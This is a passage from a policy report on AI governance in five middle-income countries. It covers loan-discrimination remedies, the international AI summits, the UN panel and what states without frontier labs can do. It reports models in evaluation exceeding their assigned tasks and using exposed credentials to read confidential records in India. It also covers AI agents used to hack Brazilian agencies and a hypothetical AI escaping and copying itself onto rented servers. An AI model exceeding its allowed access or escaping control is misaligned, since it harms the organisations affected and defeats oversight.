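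Provinces also object to the bill, because they run most of the registries it would restrict. The senate of Corrientes, a north-eastern province, asked for respect for provincial powers in its *Resolución Nº 14* and listed six articles of concern. Such objections could matter in the national Senate, where each province has three seats.

An alternative bill in the lower house, Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, would also allow automated companies and DAOs, but its summary adds identification of their real owners, human responsibility and safeguards for third parties. Combining the two bills would keep most of what Milei wants for investors and give victims a person to hold responsible.

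### One unfair loan refusal in four countries

Suppose a bank uses AI to decide on small loans, with no human involved. The model has no data on applicants' caste, ethnicity, race or nationality, but it does have their addresses. It approves 700 of 1,000 applicants from one district but only 450 of 1,000 from another, although their incomes and repayment records are just as good. Most people in the second district belong to a group that has long faced discrimination, such as a caste in India, an ethnic minority in Indonesia, a racial group in South Africa or Bolivian immigrants in Argentina.

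A refused applicant needs a reason for the refusal, a fresh decision, compensation, and a way to make the bank fix the model. Proving discrimination is the hardest part, because the applicant sees only one letter and the evidence is in the bank's records of all 2,000 decisions.

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) requires a bank to explain in writing its main reasons for refusing a loan, and forbids discrimination in lending by sex, caste or religion. If the bank rejects a complaint or ignores it for 30 days, the applicant can go to the RBI's free ombudsman. But the ombudsman doesn't review commercial judgements, and the bank would argue that a loan refusal is one. The constitution bans caste discrimination by state-owned banks, and no general law extends the ban to private ones. The new data law provides no right to human review, and its fines go to the government instead of the victim. The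 most promising route is to persuade the RBI to inspect the bank, since the RBI can demand records and order changes. An inspection could get the bank's model fixed, but it wouldn't compensate the applicant.

An Indonesian applicant has more legal rights. Financial regulations generally require a bank to explain a refusal. The data law lets the applicant object to the automated decision and claim compensation in court. It also requires companies to assess how such systems affect people's data rights. A 2008 law against racial and ethnic discrimination also allows claims for damages. The applicant would still have to find evidence about other borrowers, without a dedicated data agency to help. The draft Presidential Regulation is unlikely to change this unless its ethics rules include a way to complain.

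South Africa has the strongest remedies. Its National Credit Act of 2005 lets lenders choose their own scoring models, but not models built on a statistical analysis that sorts borrowers by a prohibited ground such as race. It also bans indirect discrimination, which matters here because the bank would say it used only addresses. On request, the bank must give its dominant reason for the refusal in writing.

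The South African applicant can then go to an Equality Court, which is designed to be used without a lawyer. Once the applicant makes a plausible case, the bank has to prove that it didn't discriminate or that the discrimination was fair. The court can award damages and order an audit of the bank's practices, which can cover the 2,000 records. A separate claim under POPIA doesn't require proof that the bank was negligent. The applicant may still find it difficult to collect enough evidence for a plausible case, and a case could take years.

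Argentina's 1988 anti-discrimination law lets the applicant sue to stop the discrimination and recover damages, and it names nationality as a protected ground. The Supreme Court has eased the burden of proof, so strong signs of discrimination can be enough to make the defendant justify its conduct. The data-protection agency's guidance gives people the right to ask for the logic behind a harmful automated decision. But the data law's restriction on purely automated decisions applies to courts and public bodies, not private banks. Milei's government has also closed INADI, the agency that took discrimination complaints, so a lawsuit is now the main option.

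| Remedy | India | Indonesia | South Africa | Argentina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the refusal | Yes, in writing | Generally yes | Yes, on request | Logic of the decision, on request |
| Challenge to a fully automated decision | No general right | Right to object | Right to respond, with information on the logic | No specific right against a private bank |
| Compensation | Difficult, especially from a private bank | Through the courts | Through an Equality Court or a data-protection claim | Through the courts |
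| Power to get the bank's records | RBI inspection | Financial regulator or court | Court-ordered audit or credit regulator | Mainly a court |

If an Automated company had made the loan decision in Argentina, the same discrimination law would apply, but an applicant who won might find that the lender had no money to pay. This risk is greater with small online lenders, because licensed banks have to hold capital.

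The quality of each country's remedies depends little on how much its government has written about AI. South Africa has no AI policy but offers the best chance of compensation, under laws that its parliament passed long before lenders used language models to score loans. India has the most developed guidelines, but an applicant refused by a private bank would struggle to get compensation. Brazil's bill would add bias tests before launch if regulators classed AI lending decisions as high-risk, which would help people who never suspect that the software treated them unfairly.

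Financial regulators in all four countries could make discrimination in lending easier to prove without waiting for a general AI law. They could require lenders to compare approval rates for different groups and report large gaps. Lenders would need to know their applicants' caste, race or religion, or let an outside body estimate it, and many applicants would understandably not want a lender to have that information.

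## What have these countries changed in international talks on AI?

Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa have helped to move international talks on AI from the severe risks of frontier models towards access and development, and many more countries now take part. Argentina has mostly kept its distance. Governments have issued joint declarations on AI since 2023, but none is binding. South Africa still needs help from other governments, above all the American one, because its regulators can make a South African bank open its records but have little power over the American lab that trained the bank's model.

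### From Bletchley to Paris

Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The participants included Brazil, India and Indonesia, but not Argentina or South Africa, according to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). All 28 countries and the European Union warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also agreed that developers of frontier models had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing.

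Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty* (2026) reports that a smaller group of ten countries, along with leading AI companies, signed a separate statement on safety testing. Brazil, India and Indonesia had endorsed the warning but were not among the ten. The Seoul summit of May 2024 added "innovation" and "inclusivity" to the agenda and led to the network of safety institutes.

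France held the third summit in Paris in February 2025, with India as co-chair. The summit statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission as signatories. Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa signed, but Argentina didn't. *AI Action Summit* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) reports that the United States and Britain didn't sign either.

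The Paris signatories praised the safety work of the first two summits but added little to it. Their priorities were access to AI, jobs, energy, competition and international cooperation. They also launched a public-interest AI initiative, which Research ICT Africa says was backed by $400 million. Krishnamurthy reported that the summit had sidelined discussion of AI's risks.

### Brazil's BRICS statement

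Brazil chaired BRICS in 2025 and made AI a main subject of the group's July summit in Rio de Janeiro. Four of the five countries belong to the group. BRICS's *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025) welcomes Indonesia as a new member, and the leaders issued a separate statement on AI. Three partner countries (Malaysia, Bolivia and Cuba) also endorsed the AI statement, according to D'Auria, who writes for Brazil's BRICS presidency.

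In their AI statement, BRICS leaders called for global AI governance with the United Nations "at its core". They wanted all countries to have access to AI technology and its "critical components", which presumably means chips. They also supported open-source development and fair payment for copyrighted work, which Brazil's AI bill would also require. President Lula said AI "must not be a privilege for the few" (quoted in D'Auria, *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*).

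The call for UN leadership is weaker than it sounds, because the leaders also said that global governance must "operate under national regulatory frameworks" and respect sovereignty. On those terms, the UN could host talks and help write technical standards, but it couldn't overrule a government that ignored the standards.

The guidelines cover only non-military AI, and they don't call for testing frontier models for dangerous abilities. One paragraph calls for a "prudent approach" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work. It describes the danger that a few actors would control AGI and leave everyone else poorer and more dependent. That danger is real, but the paragraph leaves out the danger of an AI system that its own developers can't control. Elsewhere the leaders did say humans should keep "ultimate authority and oversight".

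BRICS foreign ministers repeated the call for UN-led governance in September 2025, at a meeting chaired by India, according to SAnews' *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance* (2025). The original statement also said that governments must avoid duplicating each other's efforts "at all costs", which the group has followed less closely. China, a founding member, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in late July 2025, weeks after the Rio summit. By July 2026, 29 countries had signed the agreement to establish it, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

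### South Africa's G20

Indonesia, India, Brazil and South Africa chaired the G20, a group of large economies, one after another from 2022 to 2025. South Africa's summit in Johannesburg in November 2025 was the last chance in that run to put AI for development on the agenda.

The United States boycotted the G20 summit. allAfrica reported that South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, had the declaration adopted at the start of the meeting instead of the end. Argentina's foreign minister said his country could not support it, according to a headline in The Citizen's *Highlights from the declaration of the first G20 summit*. He objected to the wording on the Middle East rather than on AI. South Africa still announced that the G20 had adopted the text by consensus. The *Leaders’ Declaration Analysis Report* (2026) from IEJ, a South African economic think tank, calls this a "massive diplomatic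 success".

The main promise on AI at the G20 summit in South Africa was the AI for Africa Initiative, a platform for the G20 and the African Union to cooperate. Digital Policy Alert's *G20 leaders adopted declaration in South Africa summit* says the initiative is meant to improve access to computing power, skilled people, datasets and infrastructure, and support "Africa-centric" sovereign AI. Money and technical help are voluntary, so the initiative depends on continued interest from richer members.

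That interest is now harder to secure. The United States took over the G20 presidency in December 2025, and President Trump said he would not invite South Africa to the 2026 summit. Britain and South Korea will host the 2027 and 2028 summits, so none of the five will set the G20's agenda before 2029.

### India's summit

India hosted the fourth AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers of the summit's declaration. Early reports gave lower numbers because governments kept joining after the summit, as IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) explains. The list includes Brazil, India, Indonesia, the United States, Britain and China, but not Argentina or South Africa.

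The words "safety" and "risk" don't appear in the declaration. The closest passage recognises the importance of "security in AI systems" and of voluntary measures led by industry. Most of the rest takes note of voluntary projects, including a charter on access to AI resources, a collection of successful AI uses that other countries can copy, and a guide to retraining workers. The text contains no promise to adopt frameworks for sovereign AI, although Research ICT Africa says the signatories committed to doing so.

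Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as strong on investment but weaker on binding commitments. Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026) reported criticism that the declaration was too generic to protect the public. Research ICT Africa welcomed the broader agenda but complained that the declaration barely addressed shortages of computing power and capital, and that the summit created no new coalition.

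The declaration doesn't mention the UN either. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) criticises the weak connection to UN processes and warns that parallel initiatives could develop in isolation. The omission probably made it easier for the United States to sign, since the country had voted against the UN's new AI panel earlier that month.

| Declaration | Severe risk | Testing | Access to computing power |
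|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models | Developers should test frontier models, and governments should build up their own tools and skills | Not mentioned, though it supports capacity-building in developing countries |
| Paris, 2025 | No specific danger from frontier models | Only "audit", as one subject of the public-interest initiative | Another subject of the same initiative |
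| BRICS statement on AI, 2025 | Unspecified "long-term risks"; AGI could increase inequality and dependence | Independent audits for bias | Cooperation on access to technology and "critical components" |
| New Delhi, 2026 | None | A voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks | Cheaper and wider access to "AI resources", with a voluntary charter |

The later texts say more about access, but none contains a commitment to supply chips. In November 2026, nine months after endorsing the New Delhi wording, the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Brazil and Indonesia, which had also endorsed it.

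### The UN panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. A scientific panel reports on AI each year, and governments, companies and civil society discuss it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the panel's 40 members and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach". The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* gives the result as 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay voted no with the United States, and only Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Indonesia, South Africa and the other three must therefore have voted yes or been among the 72 of the UN's 193 members that did not vote. Indonesia and South Africa probably voted yes, because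 the Group of 77, their bloc of developing countries, spoke in favour of fair inclusion in AI governance and regretted that there was a vote.

The panel published its first report in July 2026. According to Tanner and colleagues, it found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. It also warned that clear evidence of a danger might come too late for governments to act. The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

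Balaraman Ravindran, who led the drafting of India's AI guidelines, presented the panel's findings on security to the Dialogue in Geneva. In the United Nations' transcript of the session, *Setting the Scene*, he lists loss of control and deception by AI systems among the unsolved problems. He also says that failures are harder to predict in developing countries, where data is scarce and developers know less about local conditions, so he treats severe risk and unequal access as partly the same problem.

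The Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July. Tanner and colleagues say that all 193 member states took part, but CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) counts delegations from 163. More than 1,500 written submissions came in beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

The results were closer to the governments' ranking. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the four areas where the co-chairs saw views converging:

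- AI could help development if countries build skills and institutions as well as gaining access.
- Countries need investment and cooperation to close gaps in computing power, data and skills.
- Governments and companies should protect human rights, and children in particular, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

None of these mentions loss of control or tests of frontier models, although Ravindran had described those problems on the first day.

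UN agencies also presented an expanded online directory of their AI projects, training courses and fellowships. In the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a UNESCO official says the agencies have 623 capacity-building initiatives, and only 87 of them involve more than one agency. The directory may help a ministry find a course, but it doesn't provide the computing power governments had asked for. The Dialogue's current mandate ends with its next meeting, in New York in May 2027.

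### Where the five disagree

| Text | Brazil | India | Indonesia | South Africa | Argentina |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Paris, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| BRICS statement on AI, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not a member |
| G20 declaration, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refused to support it |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

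Brazil is the clearest supporter of UN-led rules. But it accepted the New Delhi text, which does not mention the UN, so it seems to prefer UN leadership but not require it. Brazil has also influenced ideas about how such talks should work. At the Dialogue, a panellist recommended guidelines from NETmundial, a Brazilian-led process on internet governance, as a model for bringing governments, companies and civil society together on AI.

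India took over the BRICS chair for 2026, attended the G7 summit in France as a guest, and got both the United States and China to endorse its declaration. It has also joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. This gives India many partners to bargain with, but its position changes depending on whom it is working with. The UN was central when India chaired a meeting of BRICS ministers in September 2025, but the text from the meeting India hosted five months later didn't mention it.

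Indonesia has endorsed every text in the table but has led none of these talks since its G20 presidency in 2022. It is unclear why South Africa didn't endorse the New Delhi declaration, which twelve other African countries endorsed and which has much in common with what South Africa had sought at the G20.

Argentina is close to Washington, though less consistently than its reputation suggests. It joined Pax Silica in June 2026. According to Tanner and colleagues, participants in a July discussion said that many of its members wanted assurances about access to American frontier models after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. But Argentina didn't join the United States in voting against the UN panel, and it stayed off the New Delhi list even though the United States was on it. President Milei's dislike of international AI rules may explain this better than loyalty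 to Trump.

These five are also unusual among developing countries. According to the United Nations, a speaker at the Dialogue cited the panel's finding that 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, are not meaningfully engaged in the main international discussions. Brazil, India and Indonesia have taken part in those discussions since Bletchley, so their presence doesn't show that Malawi or Laos has a voice.

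### What the United States and China discuss alone

In September 2026 the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping returned to the subject in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without describing them, while China's account stressed human control. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) notes that the written statements did not include this.

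The United States and China, the two countries with frontier labs, are discussing superintelligence, military AI and serious incidents without other countries. Other governments had already left much of this out of their agreements. The BRICS guidelines exclude military uses, and the New Delhi declaration covers neither superintelligence nor military AI. These governments can still negotiate over access to AI, languages, child safety and everyday uses.

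This arrangement could hurt middle-income countries most when there is an incident. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has publicly promised to warn third countries. If an AI agent escaped from an American lab and attacked servers in São Paulo, the Chinese government might hear about it before the Brazilian government did.

The bilateral talks could also help the UN. Participants in the July discussion doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models. A working channel between the two for such incidents would be a start, and other countries could ask to join it or receive its warnings.

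### Did the wider agenda weaken work on catastrophic risk?

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the frontier lab Anthropic, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity" and wanted the next one to pay more attention to AI's security risks. He has commercial reasons to favour some rules over others, but the summit texts support his complaint. In little more than two years, governments went from warning of catastrophe to issuing a declaration without the word "risk", while the models became far more capable.

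Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, see the UN forum as a rare opportunity for cooperation as other routes close. Research ICT Africa argues that safety talks had focused on frontier risks and ignored harms already common in its region, such as targeted hate and discrimination. A government whose citizens face those harms has little reason to send a minister to talks that don't address them.

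Attendance supports this second view, though less strongly than it first appears. Participation grew from 29 governments and organisations at Bletchley to 92 endorsers in New Delhi and 163 delegations in Geneva, but Britain had chosen to keep the Bletchley meeting small. More importantly, Brazil, India and Indonesia were at Bletchley in 2023 and accepted its strongly worded warning about catastrophic harm.

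Rich countries also did much to weaken the safety agenda. France had already moved away from it at the Paris summit, and the United States rejected even the milder text produced there. India shares the responsibility, as co-chair in Paris and host in New Delhi, but it could hardly have kept the Bletchley wording and still got the United States to sign.

The UN panel is the best evidence that a wider group can take severe risks seriously. Developing countries supported it over American objections, and its first report covers loss of control as well as unequal access. But there is no sign that governments will act on what the report says about loss of control. If the co-chairs' summary in May 2027 again omits the subject, Amodei's side will have the stronger argument.

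## Can countries without frontier labs reduce the risks of frontier AI?

Governments without a frontier lab can't order changes to a frontier model during training. They can set terms for selling the finished model, inspect data centres on their soil, share reports of failures, bargain as a group and prepare for attacks. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, is sceptical of much of this. He argues that such countries' attempts to constrain frontier developers always had little effect and now backfire, so these governments should concentrate on how people in their own countries use AI.

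*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) tested this view against the laws, guidance and bills of 20 jurisdictions without a frontier lab, including Brazil, India and South Africa. As of 30 July 2026, only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and most duties fell on companies and public bodies that use AI. The paper concludes that these governments have already made the shift Leicht recommends. That doesn't prove Leicht right, since the governments may simply have regulated whoever was easiest to reach.

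### Making safety tests a condition of sale

A government could require a model to pass a safety test before its developer can sell it there. If the market is valuable enough, the developer complies, and it may then meet the same standard everywhere to avoid running two versions. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect, after the European Union's success in spreading its rules. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) attributes it to the high cost of compliance and companies' fear of being shut out of a large market.

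This reduces risk only if the test leads the developer to change the model, not just its documentation. Schwab and colleagues cite some researchers who argue that a lab can sell an identical model everywhere and write fuller documents for Europe. Others reply that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so customising them for each market would cost too much. The answer probably depends on what the test finds. If it exposes a flaw that the developer fixes in training, users everywhere benefit.

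Indonesia has used access to its market to press an AI company for safeguards. In January 2026 it blocked Grok, xAI's chatbot, after users made sexual deepfakes of real people with it, and restored access about three weeks later in return for promised safeguards. Other governments were pressing xAI at the same time, so the promise can't be credited to Indonesia alone. Indonesia was also responding to visible harm, which is easier than demanding a test for a danger that may never appear.

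A condition of sale also does little to stop attackers abroad. *Agente de IA invade órgãos do governo brasileiro em novos ataques* (França, 2026) describes a report by the security company CrowdStrike on a Chinese-speaking operator who used AI agents to break into Brazilian government bodies. The agents ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude models, with ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Llama 3 as backups. Blocking Claude in Brazil would not have stopped the operator. Safeguards built into Claude for all users might have slowed the attack, but the operator could have switched to the local copy of Llama.

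### Would a lab comply or leave?

Suppose a country's testing rule would cost a lab $50 million a year in staff, local-language tests and delayed releases. The lab earns $80 million a year there and spends half of that on running its models, so leaving would cost it $40 million in lost profit. It stays only if:

cost of complying < lost revenue − cost of serving the country

Suppose five countries of the same size have such a rule. If they agree on one test, it costs $60 million, slightly more than a single country's test because it covers more languages.

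| Countries with the rule | Cost of complying | Profit lost by leaving | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $50 million | $40 million | Leave |
| Five, each with its own test | $250 million | $200 million | Leave all five |
| Five, with one shared test | $60 million | $200 million | Comply |
| Two, with the same shared test | $60 million | $80 million | Comply |

A coalition's strength here comes from accepting a common test. Size alone adds nothing, because five countries' separate tests fail just as one country's test does. The common test would survive even if three members left.

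The example leaves out what the countries would lose if the lab left. If people in one country gain $300 million a year from the model and could recover two-thirds of that by switching to a rival, the lab's departure costs the country $100 million, more than twice what it costs the lab. A lab that knows this may threaten to leave even when it would rather comply. But a rival willing to take the test would win the whole market, which makes the threat less believable.

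Labs can also stay and break the rule. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) analyses this choice mathematically for rules that require developers to open up their models. Under some combinations of penalty and required openness, the developer keeps its model closed and accepts the penalty, which leaves both companies in the analysis worse off without increasing openness. If the penalty and the requirement are both too high, the developer withdraws. In the bargaining example, a single yearly fine of $10 million would be much cheaper than a $50 million test. That fine is about the maximum under the lower reading of Brazil's AI bill.

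*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) warns that developers might leave even Britain if it imposed requirements they did not already meet elsewhere. Argentina and South Africa, with much smaller economies, have more reason to worry. They could reduce the risk of developers leaving by requiring a test that labs already take for the EU, which would add little to the labs' costs. But binding tests are rare. Outside the EU, Schwab and colleagues' detailed count finds only one binding duty on developers to evaluate their models, in South Korea, though their abstract says there are none.

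### Do countries compete to have the weakest rules?

Countries that want investment might instead offer developers a place to avoid rules. The US state of Arizona did this with self-driving cars. In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars because the company had no testing permit. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, whose governor welcomed them and promised lighter regulation. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian there, and the governor suspended the tests.

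The clearest evidence of the same thing in frontier AI would be a lab moving a training run or a dangerous experiment soon after another country tightened its rules, with documents linking the two. A government dropping a safety requirement in return for a specific investment would also count. Neither has a well-documented case in the five countries.

AI developers move their computing to get around other kinds of rules, as Chinese companies did when they rented American chips abroad. At least one government is willing to compete for AI developers by regulating less, since President Milei is openly offering Argentina as a place to develop AI without regulation. But low regulation had not brought Argentina a frontier data centre by late 2026, probably because labs currently have few binding safety rules to escape.

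Schwab and colleagues studied bills from Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria that would place some of the most demanding duties outside the EU on developers. A race to deregulate would produce the opposite. However, none of these bills has become law, and it would be useful to know whether fear of losing investment is part of the reason.

Weak rules can also spread when countries aren't competing for investment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that developing countries will choose between European, Chinese and Indian approaches based more on the cost of adopting each one than on the quality of the rights it offers, and that India presents its approach as the cheapest. A government with few inspectors might choose light rules even if no company had asked for them.

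### Inspecting data centres

A host government could require a data centre's operator to declare its chips and its largest computing jobs, then send inspectors to check. The inspectors could count the chips, compare the count with import records and measure the electricity supply. Logs of network traffic would help them tell training from ordinary use, because chips in training exchange data constantly.

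Inspections reduce frontier risk only if dangerous work happens at the inspected site. This is possible, since a 500-megawatt centre like the one proposed for Patagonia, filled with the chips planned for Brazil's supercomputer and running as one machine, could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 24 days. But a lab that wanted to avoid inspections could train in the United States instead. Inspections in the five countries would work much better as part of an agreement that also covered American and Chinese sites.

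*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that an agreement to slow AI development would need inspections because each side would want proof that the other had slowed down. It also describes a hypothetical future in which an AI system escapes its developer and copies itself to many rented servers. Governments would then have to find and delete every copy, so even small hosts would matter a great deal. An authority that already knew who ran the large data centres in São Paulo or Mumbai would have a head start.

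Brazil and Argentina have unusually relevant experience with mutual inspection. In 1991 they set up ABACC, a joint agency whose Argentine inspectors check nuclear material at Brazilian sites and whose Brazilian inspectors check it at Argentine ones. ABACC helped the two former nuclear rivals trust each other, but some disputes over secrecy remained. In 2004 Brazil shielded its centrifuges from international inspectors' view to protect the design, and the two sides later agreed on limited access. Data-centre operators would similarly object to exposing customers' data and model weights. Software is also harder to inspect than uranium, because an operator can change what a chip is doing within seconds.

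### Sharing reports of incidents

India has already received warnings directly from AI developers. According to a 15 October 2026 alert in the *Advisories* of CERT-In, the government's computer emergency team, several developers voluntarily told it that their models had entered the live systems of Indian organisations during research and evaluation. The models had gone beyond their assigned tasks and read business records, including personal and confidential data. They gained access using credentials that organisations had left exposed in places such as public code repositories.

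None of the affected organisations had noticed the attack. This is the best argument for making developers report incidents, because India already requires cyber incidents to be reported within six hours, but victims can't report attacks they don't know about. Developers contacted India though no public arrangement between governments required it, which is encouraging, but nobody outside the labs can tell how many similar incidents they didn't disclose.

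Schwab and colleagues break an enforceable reporting duty into four parts: who receives the report, what event triggers it, how soon it is due and what happens if the company doesn't send it. They found no binding duty in force outside the EU for model developers to report serious incidents. They also found no public body whose job is to combine reports about different models and companies. If one model misused exposed credentials in India, Brazil and Indonesia, each country might treat the case as a local failure.

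Pooling information can reveal such patterns. *Serangan Siber Berbasis AI Meningkat, 1.000 Server Terpantau Aktif Sejak Oktober* (Ginanjar, 2026) reports that a Japan-led international investigation found about 1,000 servers suspected of launching AI-based attacks. The five could start with a common form and a shared list of contacts, which would cost very little.

Companies may disclose less if reporting an incident can lead to a fine or lawsuit. India's proposed incident database avoids penalties for that reason, but without any penalties, companies can easily stay silent. A better rule would protect companies that report promptly and punish those that conceal serious incidents. Countries that can't enforce this against a foreign lab could pass their evidence to the EU's AI Office, which can demand information from developers and restrict a model's sale in Europe.

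### Bargaining together

India got commitments from 13 developers at its February 2026 summit, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Sarvam AI. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) says the companies agreed to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to strengthen testing in neglected languages and cultures. Both promises are useful, but they are voluntary and neither requires a test for dangerous abilities. A single host also negotiated them when companies wanted good publicity.

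Vaccine purchasing is a better model for joint bargaining. Since the late 1970s, Latin American governments have pooled orders through the Pan American Health Organization to get lower prices. Governments could also pool their AI contracts and ask every supplier for the same safety evidence. Japan's government purchasing rules for generative AI already include testing, with a new check after a major model update. Governments can set contract terms without a new law, but the terms influence a frontier lab only if public contracts are worth enough to it.

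To bargain with the United States or China, a country needs something those governments can't easily get elsewhere. Singh and colleagues' collection includes a proposal for India to develop strengths such as packaging and testing processors, then use them in negotiations. Forethought, a research group, suggests that countries exploit America's need for allies in its competition with China. That advice assumes that American companies will probably build superintelligence and that the race with China is close enough for allies to matter. Forethought aims it mainly at rich democracies such as Japan and South Korea. Of the five countries, only India seems to have comparable leverage.

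A coalition could easily split. Washington could, for example, offer to ease its chip licensing requirements for Brazil or Indonesia if they abandoned the others. Chatham House adds that building a separate coalition for each issue is flexible but stretches scarce diplomatic resources and weakens the overall political effect. The five would probably do better to join an existing network on one narrow subject, such as shared tests, than to found a general alliance.

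### Joining or forcing a limit on dangerous AI

Some researchers want an international agreement to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it can be done safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead the agreement as the first members of its executive council. Other states with significant power or specific leverage over AI development could join the council later. Middle-income countries without frontier labs would mostly be asked to accept the limits and help verify them.

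The plan assumes that both superpowers will come to see superintelligence as a grave threat. *The Coalition*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for such an agreement, points out that enemies have cooperated before. China's Nationalists and Communists, for example, suspended their civil war to fight Japan. But they faced an invasion that neither could deny, whereas governments still disagree about whether superintelligence is close or especially dangerous.

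A more radical idea is for middle powers to form an agreement without the superpowers. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware to non-members and imports of AI services from them. Penalties would grow as a non-member pursued more dangerous research, up to full economic isolation. In one version, the agreement takes effect once members have at least 20% of both world population and world GDP. The five countries together have about a quarter of the world's people but about 8% of its GDP at market exchange rates. With the EU, they would pass both thresholds.

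Reaching the thresholds wouldn't guarantee enough pressure. The five export few of the products that frontier labs need, so the hardware controls would depend on places such as Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. A superpower that thought it was months away from a decisive advantage might accept even very large temporary losses. Members would also have to give up foreign AI services and withstand retaliation from the United States, which could target them one at a time. A government that considers extinction unlikely would have little reason to make these sacrifices, so the plan depends heavily on first persuading governments of the danger.

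Deterrence by force is even less suited to most of these countries. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines an argument by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that states will forcibly stop a rival's race to superintelligence, first with cyberattacks on data centres and then perhaps with physical strikes. To do so, a state would have to detect the project, be able to damage it and be willing to risk retaliation. India has nuclear weapons and might have some of the necessary capabilities, but it is hard to imagine Brazil or Indonesia making such a threat credible against the United States.

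### Preparing for AI-assisted attacks

Governments can protect their own systems without permission from a lab or a superpower. The work includes finding exposed passwords, fixing software quickly, keeping backups and practising what to do when a payment system fails. It can reduce the damage from attacks these countries already face, but it can't prevent a lab from losing control of a model or protect people from an engineered pathogen.

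The main difficulty is the speed of attacks. CERT-In found that AI agents had cut the time between breaking in and causing serious damage from days to a few hours. Victims who fixed only part of the problem were attacked again within days. The weaknesses were conventional, though, so basic security would still help. Juwita (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity agency urges stronger defenses as AI exposes new vulnerabilities* that in October 2026 agencies and large organisations in the United States, Britain, the EU, Singapore and Japan responded quickly by taking websites offline while they fixed a problem known as PHP2Shell. To do the same, a country has to know which systems are vulnerable and which it can safely switch off.

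Of the five countries, India has issued the most specific public warnings since September. After its October alert on AI agents, CERT-In warned in November that attackers were using AI to steal money from lenders, financial technology firms and payment companies. Prokerala's *CERT-In warns of AI-driven cyberattacks targeting payment systems across sectors* (2026) reports that the agency then extended the warning to technology firms that support government payments. Some attackers were changing business records or approvals to make fraudulent payments look legitimate. CERT-In has also published a blueprint for defending against AI-assisted attacks and a list of 15 basic controls for small businesses. It isn't clear how many organisations have followed them.

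In September, Indonesia's central bank was strengthening the security of digital payments (Waluyo, 2026, *Risiko AI Meningkat, Bank Indonesia Perkuat Keamanan Sistem Keuangan Digital*). By 10 November, the national cyber agency, BSSN, was running simulations, and the digital ministry had told public bodies to strengthen their defences. Deputy digital minister Nezar Patria said the ministry was still waiting for BSSN to tell it what to do (Almira, 2026, *Komdigi dan BSSN Siapkan Langkah Atasi Lonjakan Serangan Siber*). Two days later, CNN Indonesia's *Antisipasi Serangan Agen AI, Komdigi Siapkan Regulasi* (2026) reported that the ministry was preparing regulation. New rules may help eventually, but a ministry needs its instructions in advance when an attack takes hours.

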